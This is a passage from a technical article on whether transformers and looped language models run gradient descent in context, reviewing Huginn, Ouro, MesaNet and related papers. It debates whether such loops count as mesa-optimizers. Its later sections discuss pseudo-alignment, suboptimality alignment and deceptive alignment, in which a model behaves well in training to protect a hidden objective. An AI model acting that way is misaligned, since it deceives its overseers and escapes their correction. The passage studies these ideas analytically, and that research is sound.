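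A standard block with input injection might react differently. If it stores an estimate of the weights and recalculates the residuals from the labels at every loop, it would correct a foreign estimate and return to 6. Any other method with a stable fixed point that depends only on the prompt would do the same. To identify gradient descent, one would have to measure the error after each loop and check that it shrinks in each direction at the rate expected from the prompt's covariance.

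## Do language models learn such procedures without being trained on regression?

There is no good evidence yet that they do. Researchers trained the models in the previous sections on prompts made for the task, but a language model trains on ordinary text. Its ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a by-product of predicting the next token. In 2022, a group at Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft argued that this ability is also a form of gradient descent, but later tests undercut most of their evidence. Looped language models seem more likely to contain such a procedure, but researchers have mostly studied whether the loops converge and how well the models perform.

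### Does a prompt act like fine-tuning?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from a fact about linear layers. When gradient descent trains such a layer, the change to its weight matrix is a sum with one term per training example:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top.$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input and $e_i$ is the error signal at its output, multiplied by minus the step size. Attention without the softmax has the same form. If $x'_i$ are the token vectors of the examples in the prompt, they add the following to the attention output for a query vector $q$:

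$$\Big(\sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\, q,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the value and key matrices. Attending to the examples therefore has the same effect as adding the bracket to the layer's weights. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

This algebra works for every linear attention layer, whatever its weights. In a real gradient step, $e_i$ measures how wrong the output was and is zero when the fit is perfect. But $W_V x'_i$, the value matrix times a token vector, need not measure an error. The hand-made loop in section 2 runs gradient descent because its label row holds the errors on the examples.

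The case therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification data sets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. To make fine-tuning more like prompting, they changed only the key and value matrices, in a single pass and in the order of the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, the smaller model correctly answered 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected, and the larger model 89%. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in loosely similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

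The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence that the two methods work alike than it appears, because prompting was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 92.7% of cases correctly with the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning. Even if the methods had nothing in common, prompting would be right on about 92.7% of the cases that fine-tuning corrected, and the measured share was 91.8%. On most of the other data sets, the overlap was higher than prompting's accuracy, but that may partly be because some cases are easy for any method.

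*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. The similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 over five data sets for both trained and untrained models. The similarity of changes in attention weights was somewhat higher for the trained models (0.22 versus 0.15).

They also found a flaw in the original measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which leaves part of that output in both differences. Two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, would then score 0.25, which is higher than either model's average. Without the scaling, the smaller model's score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

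Another objection is that fine-tuning works backwards through the network, so the change to layer 5 depends on what the layers above it do with its output, whereas when a model reads a prompt, layer 5 receives information only from the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning with the same limit, training each layer on its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

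That objection doesn't apply to the transformers trained on regression. Their gradient steps improve a small linear model that exists only in the hidden state, and a forward pass can compute those steps. A language model might fit a small inner model in the same way, without anything like fine-tuning itself.

### What tests on LLaMa can rule out

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) made a broader comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, using Meta's language model LLaMa-7B. They gave it one to eight examples from each of four data sets, either in the prompt or as training data. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, guessing that an inner model might be there.

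The model's ten most likely next tokens matched less closely between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On news topics, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

These results count heavily against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning, but they are much weaker evidence on whether there is a small inner model. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis and acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights. In section 2's construction, the inner model is not stored in the weights anyway.

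Two of their other arguments are weaker. One is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples, while gradient descent on a batch is not, because it adds up the contributions of all examples. But in a language model each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes even a gradient-descent loop depend on order. The one-dimensional loop from section 2 shows this with $A = 0.2$, inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 5, and a query of 3. If each example can use only itself and earlier examples, the prediction after two loops is 5.70 with the smaller input first and 5.64 with the larger one first. Shen and colleagues also report better evidence, that LLaMa is much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning methods that take examples one at a time.

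The other argument, which is based on counting zeros, can't rule out the construction. Hand-made key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMa's size, while LLaMa's actual matrices are much denser. But rotating the coordinates of the token vectors can fill a hand-made matrix with nonzero numbers without changing what the network computes.

A more basic difference is that a regression prompt contains everything needed to find the hidden weights, while a language prompt may not contain what is needed to answer it. Suppose a prompt lists three English words with their Spanish translations and then gives the word "bread". The model must have learned the answer, "pan", in training, because the examples only indicate which task to perform. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models may often recognise a task in this way and then rely on what they learned earlier.

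### Two ways to learn from a prompt

Gibson, Cui and Reddy's *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026) shows both behaviours in one small architecture. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed collection of ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

With few chains in the collection, the model learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence and then used transition probabilities stored in its weights. This failed on new chains. With many chains, it learned to count which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and this worked on new chains too. With an intermediate number of chains, it first learned to count, then switched to identifying memorized chains as training continued.

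Gibson and colleagues traced the connections behind each strategy by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. The two strategies used different circuits. Each also had a cruder version that used how often states occurred but not which state followed which.

Neither circuit improves an estimate through repeated corrections. Counting gives the best-fitting transition probabilities directly, so no iteration is needed. A model can therefore learn a new rule from its prompt without running gradient descent, which makes good in-context learning poor evidence for any particular mechanism. These models are small and trained on artificial data, so we cannot infer from them which mechanism a large language model uses.

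### Huginn and Ouro

If training on text does produce an iterative optimizer, looped language models are a natural place to look for one. The two best known are Huginn, from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), and Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| | Huginn | Ouro (smaller model) |
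|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 800 billion | 7.7 trillion |
| Layers | 2 before the loop, 4 looped, 2 after | 24, all looped |
| Loops in training | Random, about 32 on average | 4 |
| Starting state | Random noise | The token vectors |
| Input injection | Yes | No |

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) counts 132 layer passes for Huginn at 32 loops and 96 for the smaller Ouro. Ouro has a gate that estimates after every loop whether to stop. Ouro's training loss scores the prediction after each loop, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Like the windowed loss in section 4, this rewards usable early predictions, so the loss is part of the reason Ouro improves gradually.

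Geiping and colleagues use gradient descent to explain Huginn's design. Gradient descent that minimises a function $E(x, y)$ over $x$, with fixed data $y$, uses $y$ at every step, so they feed the embedded prompt into every loop. This explains why Huginn's architecture would suit an optimizer, but it doesn't show what the trained model does.

Most later studies of these loops measure whether they settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once a loop changes the token's hidden state by less than 2%. Tokens settle after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) finds that successive loops change the stored keys and values less and less in both models. In many of the looped models that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* examines, each layer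 in the block approaches its own fixed point. Every loop then repeats roughly the same sequence of stages that an ordinary model goes through once.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) takes such convergence as a sign that the block approximates a fixed-point computation. But reaching a fixed point is little evidence of which algorithm the block runs, as section 7 explained. The paper also notes that looped language models lose accuracy when they run for more loops than in training, which is evidence against exact gradient descent with a safe step size.

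*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines what passes from one loop to the next by tracking concepts that a prompt implies without naming, such as the answer to a riddle. In Ouro, the readable trace of a concept disappears at the end of each loop, and the next loop derives it again. Most of the refinement is over by loop 3. In Huginn, a concept that appears by loop 2 or 3 stays readable through all 16 loops, but this is because the model receives the prompt again at each loop, not because the recurrent state preserves the concept.

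A loop that ran gradient descent would have to carry its current estimate, or the remaining errors, into the next loop, and neither pattern looks much like that. But these tests used concepts from the model's general knowledge, and a quantity inferred from examples might behave differently.

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no test of whether Huginn or Ouro takes optimization steps on in-context tasks. One could start by writing regression problems as text and checking whether the number of loops needed grows with the condition number, which is one of the comparisons in section 7.

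### Why benchmark gains do not settle the question

Looping helps these models. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's 1.4-billion and 2.6-billion-parameter versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Geiping and colleagues find that Huginn does better on school mathematics problems with extra loops, while its answers to easier questions settle after fewer.

But more loops also mean more computation, which can help in many ways. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and unlooped models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were better at combining facts. They may do this by looking up one fact after another, as in the path-following tasks of section 7, without minimising any objective.

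Comparisons of model designs don't give a clear answer either. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) changes Ouro's design into Huginn's one feature at a time and finds that input injection helps models recover information from the prompt but can interfere with quantitative reasoning. Recovering information better would help an optimizer that works on data in the prompt, but it would help just as much with looking things up.

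The benefit of looping may even come from its effect on training. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (Gong, Liu and Teng, 2025) compared a single attention layer with one looped three times, on artificial sequences. Both learned the easy sequences. On the hard ones, the single layer soon stopped improving, while the looped layer's accuracy rose from 45% to 55% later in training. Gong and colleagues conjecture that looping changes the shape of the training loss, making training less likely to stall where the loss is flat. If they are right, some of the gain comes from ordinary gradient descent on the weights, and the loops need not optimize anything when the model reads a prompt.

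### Writing any loop as a gradient step

*Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (September 2026) appears from its title to answer the question. In it, Huang and colleagues write the updates of Huginn, Ouro and other looped models as gradient steps. Let $y_l$ be a token's hidden state after $l$ loops, $B$ the shared block, and $b$ the injected prompt (zero for Ouro). Both models then compute

$$y_{l+1} = B(y_l + b).$$

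Call the block's input $o_l = y_l + b$ and its output $t_l = B(o_l)$. The framework treats $t_l$ as a target and gives each loop the local objective

$$\mathcal{L}_l = -\langle o_l, t_l \rangle,$$

which is lower the further the input extends in the direction of the target. If $t_l$ is held fixed, the gradient with respect to $y_l$ is $-t_l$. A gradient step of size $\eta$, with a decay $\lambda$ that shrinks the old state, is therefore

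$$y_{l+1} = y_l - \eta\,(-t_l + \lambda y_l) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,y_l + \eta\, t_l.$$

When $\eta = \lambda = 1$, the old state drops out and the formula becomes $y_{l+1} = t_l = B(y_l + b)$, which is the original loop.

This derivation doesn't depend on what $B$ does, so it also holds for an untrained block. With a decay of 1, the step minimises $\tfrac12\|y - t_l\|^2$, apart from a constant, so each loop sets the state to the block's output.

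For example, a block might rotate a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees. Without injection, the state goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and back to $(1, 0)$. The formula describes this as four gradient steps, but no single function of the state can fall at every step, because the state ends where it began. The objective changes with each loop because the target does. In section 2, by contrast, at every loop the objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, so anyone can check whether it falls.

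Huang and colleagues say they hold the target fixed as a convention for the algebra, and they use the framework mainly to design better loops. Two existing designs, Parcae and HyperLoop, apply a matrix when reading the state but don't use its transpose to write the result back, which a gradient step would require. Requiring the transpose raised average accuracy on commonsense questions from 59.1% to 59.3% for Parcae and from 58.9% to 59.5% for HyperLoop.

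Their own design, OperLoop, replaces the local objective with $\tfrac12\|o_l - t_l\|^2$ and shrinks the step size with each loop. At the smaller of two scales, it averaged 25.6% on mathematics, code and reasoning tests, compared with 23.9% for an unlooped model with the same training compute and almost twice the parameters. With the step size fixed at 1, its average fell to 24.4%.

Ideas from optimization can suggest useful update rules. Dai and colleagues also had success adding momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, to attention. But training shapes the block's output to predict text, and calling that output a target does not show that the loop minimises an error on the examples in a prompt.

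### A layer with a built-in optimizer

In MesaNet there is no doubt that the network solves an optimization problem, because its designers wrote the solver into each layer. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replace ordinary attention with a layer that fits a linear map $\Phi$ from keys $k_i$ to values $v_i$, two vectors that it computes for every token so far. The layer minimises

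$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \zeta_i\,\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top).$$

The layer fits $\Phi$ to the context by regularised least squares and outputs $\Phi q$ for a query $q$. The weights $\zeta_i$ let older tokens count for less, and $\Lambda$ penalises large entries in $\Phi$.

In the section 2 example, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query is 3. With equal weights and $\Lambda = 1$, the best $\Phi$ is $10/(5+1) \approx 1.67$, so the output is 5. Without the penalty, the output would be 6.

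The layer avoids inverting a matrix by using conjugate gradient, the iterative method from section 5, and can stop once the error is small enough. With no iterations, the layer reduces to a form of linear attention and would output 30 in this example. Related layers such as DeltaNet are also designed with an optimizer, but they take only one gradient step per token, on the latest token's error.

Training still determines the keys, values and queries, and therefore the regression problem that each layer solves. At sizes up to a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models in the comparison and a transformer with the same overall design. It was still worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. These results suggest that fitting a linear model to the context helps predict text, so ordinary training might favour such a procedure. Because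 MesaNet's solver is built in, the results don't show whether training would find such a procedure without one.

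## Is a loop that runs gradient descent a mesa-optimizer?

A loop that runs gradient descent comes close to the usual definition of a mesa-optimizer. Whether it qualifies depends on what counts as representing an objective. The linear loop of section 2 improves a candidate solution step by step, as ordinary gradient descent does, but it computes only the gradient of its objective, never the objective's value. Some researchers still call it a mesa-optimizer, while others think the label is uninformative. What the objective refers to matters more for safety, and the loop's objective refers only to the numbers in its prompt.

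### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. If training produces a model that is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good results in training, so it can differ from the one the programmers chose.

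The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the only search took place when a person designed it. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that structure matters because two models can behave identically in training but may behave very differently on new inputs if one pursues an internal objective and the other follows rules of thumb.

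Hubinger and colleagues don't count a system as a mesa-optimizer if its task is itself optimization, as when engineers train a network to tune the training of other networks. In-context regression is a borderline case because the loss scores only a prediction, but every prompt has a new hidden function, so the network has to do some form of learning. In 2019 they thought experiments like this, in which a network learns to adapt to new tasks, came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other research. The chain-of-thought model in section 3 is easier to exclude, since its training targets were the steps of gradient descent.

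They also argued that diverse tasks favour mesa-optimizers. Suppose a model faces $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training has $P$ units of optimization to spend, and $f(x)$ of them buy a model that can do $x$ units of optimization on the spot. The rest is spread over all the situations, so each one benefits from

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

units. Raising $x$ pays as long as one more unit costs training less than $N$ units. In regression nearly every prompt has a new hidden vector, so $N$ is practically unlimited. Hubinger and colleagues expected weight sharing and recurrence to help too, and a looped transformer has both. Regression loops are thus a favourable case, and finding gradient descent in them says less about networks trained in other ways.

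### A looser use of the word

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) use "mesa-optimizer" more broadly in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They apply it to a gradient-based learning mechanism inside a transformer to emphasize that the model acquired the mechanism through training. They do not ask whether the network evaluates its objective. In a workshop version, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues also suggest that transformers perform so well because their architecture favours such processes.

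The group's earlier regression experiments had "forced" in-context learning, as they say themselves, because every training prompt was a regression problem. In 2023 they instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case each sequence followed a rule $s_{t+1} = W^* s_t$ plus noise, with a new random orthogonal matrix $W^*$ (one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length). The hypothesis was that the model fits its own matrix $\Phi$ to the sequence so far by reducing

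$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

and then predicts $\Phi s_t$.

When the researchers supplied each element together with its predecessor, a single layer of linear attention learned one gradient step on this objective almost exactly. Six-layer linear models learned weights so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200. Standard seven-layer transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, received the elements one at a time and had to form the input-output pairs themselves. Their first layer learned to copy the previous element into the current token's state, which sets up a regression problem for the later layers.

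The evidence about those later layers is weaker. Probes could predict the next element more accurately with each layer, and the models' errors closely matched those of the proposed algorithm running one step per layer, but other algorithms could pass both tests (section 7). The models also had separate weights in every layer, so they don't show what a loop would learn. Still, the sequences didn't come with regression problems already in them. The models had to construct the problem before they could solve it, which is closer to an objective installed by training than anything in the earlier experiments.

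### The exchange on the Alignment Forum

The argument over the label began with the group's 2022 paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Commenting on a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another participant objected that most worries about optimizers concern systems that weigh consequences in the real world, which minimizing a regression loss does not involve. The reply was that the 2019 definition has no such condition. Gradient descent on a squared error is a search guided by an objective, and a rule that excluded it would also exclude the training process.

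The commenter nostalgebraist answered that the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and that these transformers don't have one. A general optimizer can take any suitable function, work out its gradient and descend it. The transformers contain one fixed calculation that happens to be the gradient of the squared error. Nostalgebraist argued that the label is vacuous unless an optimizer must be able to switch to another objective, because every program maximizes some function, even if that function just rewards doing what the program does. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point using a bottle cap, which does perfectly if the objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

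Changing the prompt can retarget the linear loop, within limits. The prompt in section 2 has inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 4 and a query of 3. If we add a third example with input 1 and label 0, the loop settles at $w = 10/6$ and predicts 5, as the MesaNet layer in section 8 did. The extra example acts as a penalty on large weights, which turns plain least squares into penalised least squares. But the loop has no setting for minimising the sum of absolute errors, which would treat the third example as an outlier and still give 6. Changing $A$ doesn't help, because it doesn't move the end point.

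The charge of vacuity fits the framework at the end of section 8 better than it fits the linear loop, because the framework's objective changes with every loop, while the linear loop's stays the same.

### Candidates, objective and origin

The loop's candidates are the weight vectors $w_t$, which it represents only indirectly, through the residuals. It updates one candidate at a time rather than selecting among several. This doesn't disqualify it as an optimizer, because gradient descent also works on one candidate at a time, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers for searching through parameters and improving them.

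The objective is harder to find. In the original two-example prompt, the mean squared error on the examples starts at 10 and falls to 2.5, 0.625 and 0.156 over three loops. The hidden state never contains these values. Its label row holds the residuals, from which an observer could calculate the error, but the loop never does so. On the tripled prompt from section 2, the first loop raises the mean squared error from 90 to 1,102.5. A system that calculated the error could reject that step, but the loop applies it, and the next loop raises the error further.

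Ordinary training doesn't have to compute a score either. Gradient descent with a fixed step size needs only the gradient, and engineers track the loss mainly to monitor progress. So anyone who counts training as an optimizer can't exclude the loop for failing to compute a score. But training has a loss function written out in code, and the loop doesn't. An engineer can replace that function, and software derives the new gradient from it.

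The paper's main text requires an "explicitly" represented objective, but the glossary in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's online version, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, requires only an "internally-represented" one. Residuals that determine both the score and its gradient arguably satisfy the glossary's definition, but probably not the main text's stricter wording.

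A mesa-optimizer must also be a product of training, which is only partly true of Gatmiry and colleagues' model. Ott writes that the trained block "necessarily" performs preconditioned gradient descent, but this is because the fixed weights allowed no alternative (section 3). Hubinger and colleagues discuss hand-coding a search procedure into a system as a way to make mesa-optimizers *less* likely, since there is then less need for one to develop in training. By that standard, the restricted loop is mostly hand-built.

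A better candidate is von Oswald and colleagues' two-loop model from 2022. Training could change every attention weight in the model, and it arrived at GD++ (section 6). The model's designers still chose to apply the layer twice and to put each input in the same column as its label.

### Would a single formula count?

Suppose a network computed the least-squares solution $(XX^\top)^{-1}Xy$ without producing any intermediate candidates. The 2019 definition, read literally, excludes this network because it does no search. A loop run to convergence would give the same answers and might count as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues can accept this difference because they classify systems by how they work internally.

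But there is no clear point at which adding loops turns a formula into a search. One loop from zero gives the formula $w_1 = \frac{1}{n}AXy$, and any larger fixed number of loops gives a longer polynomial in the data.

Von Oswald and colleagues built a mesa-layer, a forerunner of the one in MesaNet, that outputs the exact solution of a penalised least-squares problem at every position in a sequence. It updates the matrix inverse as each token arrives, without refining a rough answer. They describe such a layer as a "declarative node", which is defined by the problem its output solves. On that view, an iterative solver and a direct one are two ways to implement the same layer.

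*The ground of optimization* defines optimization differently, without reference to search or scores. A system optimizes if it tends towards a predictable target configuration, and it optimizes robustly if it gets there from a wide range of starting points. The linear loop does surprisingly badly by this standard, because it never got back to the right answer after the swap of residuals in section 7. A standard block with input injection might recover, so it could count as the more robust optimizer even though nobody has identified its algorithm.

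The choice between these definitions has little effect on the safety question. A formula and a converged loop minimize the same function and produce the same errors. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that their underlying worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A definition based on search could miss a network that optimizes such an objective without search.

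### Can the inner objective differ from the training objective?

Hubinger gave an example on AXRP in which engineers train a model on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit, then test it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that navigates expertly to the arrow has kept its ability but pursues the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not on all future data. The post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* uses "mesa-optimizer" more narrowly, to mean a learned model that optimizes something *other* than the training objective.

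The loop reduces the squared error on the examples, while training rewards a small squared error on the query. In noiseless regression, these two objectives hardly conflict. If the example inputs span all dimensions, only the true weights $w^*$ fit every label exactly, and they also answer every query correctly. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* accordingly treats least squares as the optimal method for this task.

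Before it converges, the loop can still improve on one objective while getting worse on the other. Suppose the inputs have a covariance with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the hidden vector is $(1, 1)$ and the query is $(1, -1)$, so the right answer is 0. The loop starts with the right prediction. With a step size of 0.5, it learns the first weight much faster than the second, and after four loops it predicts 0.75, even though the error on the examples has fallen at every loop. With enough loops, the second weight catches up and the prediction returns to 0.

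When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the loop leaves part of $w_t$ at zero (section 2). The loop's objective is incomplete in this case, but it doesn't conflict with the training objective.

#### Noisy labels

A real conflict appears when the labels contain errors. The usual set-up, as in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), adds random noise to the examples' labels but compares the model's prediction with the noiseless answer to the query.

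Consider a prompt with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ and a hidden vector $(1, 1)$. The correct labels are 1 and 0.1, but noise has raised the second label to 0.3. The query is $(1, 1)$, so the right answer is 2. The only vector that fits both labels is $(1, 3)$, because the small second input turns a label error of 0.2 into a weight error of 2. With a step size of 1, the linear loop gives:

| Loops | Mean squared error on the examples | Prediction | Squared error on the query |
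|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.545 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| 81 | 0.020 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 3.33 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 3.98 | 3.92 |

After loop 81, the loop keeps getting better at its own objective, which is fitting the examples, but its prediction for the query gets worse. Yang and colleagues based their training method on the assumption that more loops should improve a model's performance or leave it stable, but here that is true only for the examples.

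This also holds on average across prompts. If the hidden weights vary from prompt to prompt with variance 1 and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, then along the second direction, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 1, fitting the labels exactly gives 4, and stopping after about 45 loops gives 0.8. No method can do better than 0.8 if the weights and the noise are Gaussian. Something similar happens in ordinary training. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) shows that large neural networks can learn from the correct labels first and fit the wrong ones only after many more steps.

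A designer who trained a 45-loop model on such prompts would therefore get a step size near 1 and good predictions. The inner objective would still be to fit the noisy labels, and the model would do well only because it stopped after 45 loops. Hubinger and colleagues call this "suboptimality alignment", meaning that a model has the wrong objective but performs well because of some limitation in how it optimizes. Running the model for 450 loops would remove the limitation, and the average error along the second direction would rise from 0.8 to 3.2.

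A model with separate layers can avoid this failure if it is trained on prompts with varied noise. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained unlooped linear models on such prompts. The models learned to rescale their estimates according to the noise level and added a form of momentum, and they matched or beat many reasonable methods.

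#### A mismatch in trained models

The 2023 sequence models provide a case that nobody constructed by hand. Without training them further, von Oswald and colleagues gave them regression examples as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$. The models improved with more examples but stayed worse than proper linear regression, because the copying step in the first layer pairs every element with the next one. It correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it also pairs $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$.

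The cost of these false pairs is easy to calculate for a model that minimises $L_t$ exactly. The inputs are standard normal and $W^*$ is orthogonal, so the labels have the same spread as the inputs. In a long prompt, half the pairs follow $W^*$ and the other half show no relation on average. The best single fit is then

$$\Phi = \tfrac12 W^*,$$

so the model predicts half the right answer, however many examples it receives. A model that optimized less well might do no worse, because the fault lies in the objective.

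Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the problem by training one separator token and inserting it between examples. They also found that the false pairs explain why errors briefly rise with the first few examples before falling, a pattern researchers had also seen in language models.

#### Why this is not a goal about the world

Both failures have the form that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The optimization still works on the new prompts, but its objective no longer matches what people want. But a statistician who fits a line to bad data makes the same mistake, and we wouldn't say the line has a goal. The loop's objective is a function of the numbers in one prompt. The loop has no model of where the labels came from, cannot act to make them easier to fit, and starts again from zero with the next prompt.

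This also rules out deceptive alignment, the most serious case in the 2019 paper, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different objective from modification. Such a model would need a representation of the training process and an objective that extends beyond the current input. A regression loop can represent neither. The noisy-label error is a failure to generalize, and better training data or a better stopping rule can fix it.

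### What carries over to other networks

The results weaken one argument against mesa-optimizers, that neural networks are unlikely to learn an internal optimization algorithm because such algorithms are too complicated or inefficient. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion who accepted the label "mesa-optimizer" made this point, but agreed that the objectives found so far concern only how well a model fits data. Whether training would favour objectives about real-world outcomes remained a separate question.

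Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient-based training may never find an algorithm if most of it must be in place before performance improves. In this respect, gradient descent is unusually easy for a transformer to learn, because a single step removes much of the error (section 2) and later steps can reuse the same operation. Half of a planning algorithm might not improve performance at all, so success with regression is weak evidence that training would find a planner.

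The experiments also show little about how training selects an objective. Mahankali and colleagues' best single layer, for instance, takes a linear least-squares step even when the training functions are nonlinear (section 2). Hubinger and colleagues would call this approximate alignment, in which the model can't represent the training objective exactly. Here the architecture largely determined the objective before training began. A larger network could represent many objectives that fit its training data equally well, and the safety concern is which of them it would learn.

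The best argument for the label "mesa-optimizer" comes from the models with the fewest restrictions. Nobody specified GD++ in the two-loop model or regression in the sequence models, yet both appear to reduce a squared error that one can state in advance. The best argument against the label is that neither model has been shown to contain anything that evaluates an objective or could exchange it for another. The first argument seems strong enough to justify the word in its broad 2023 sense, but it doesn't justify carrying over the fears associated with the word in 2019, most of which concern systems that plan.

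A regression experiment could still show something about how training selects an objective. On noiseless prompts, minimising squared errors and minimising absolute errors give the same answer, so a standard looped block trained on such prompts could learn either objective. On the three-example prompt above, minimising squared errors gives 5 and minimising absolute errors gives 6. Yang and colleagues' test with noisy labels (section 4) measured the size of the errors, which doesn't show which objective the block had learned. Prompts closer in size to those used in training, with a single badly wrong label, would be a more direct test.
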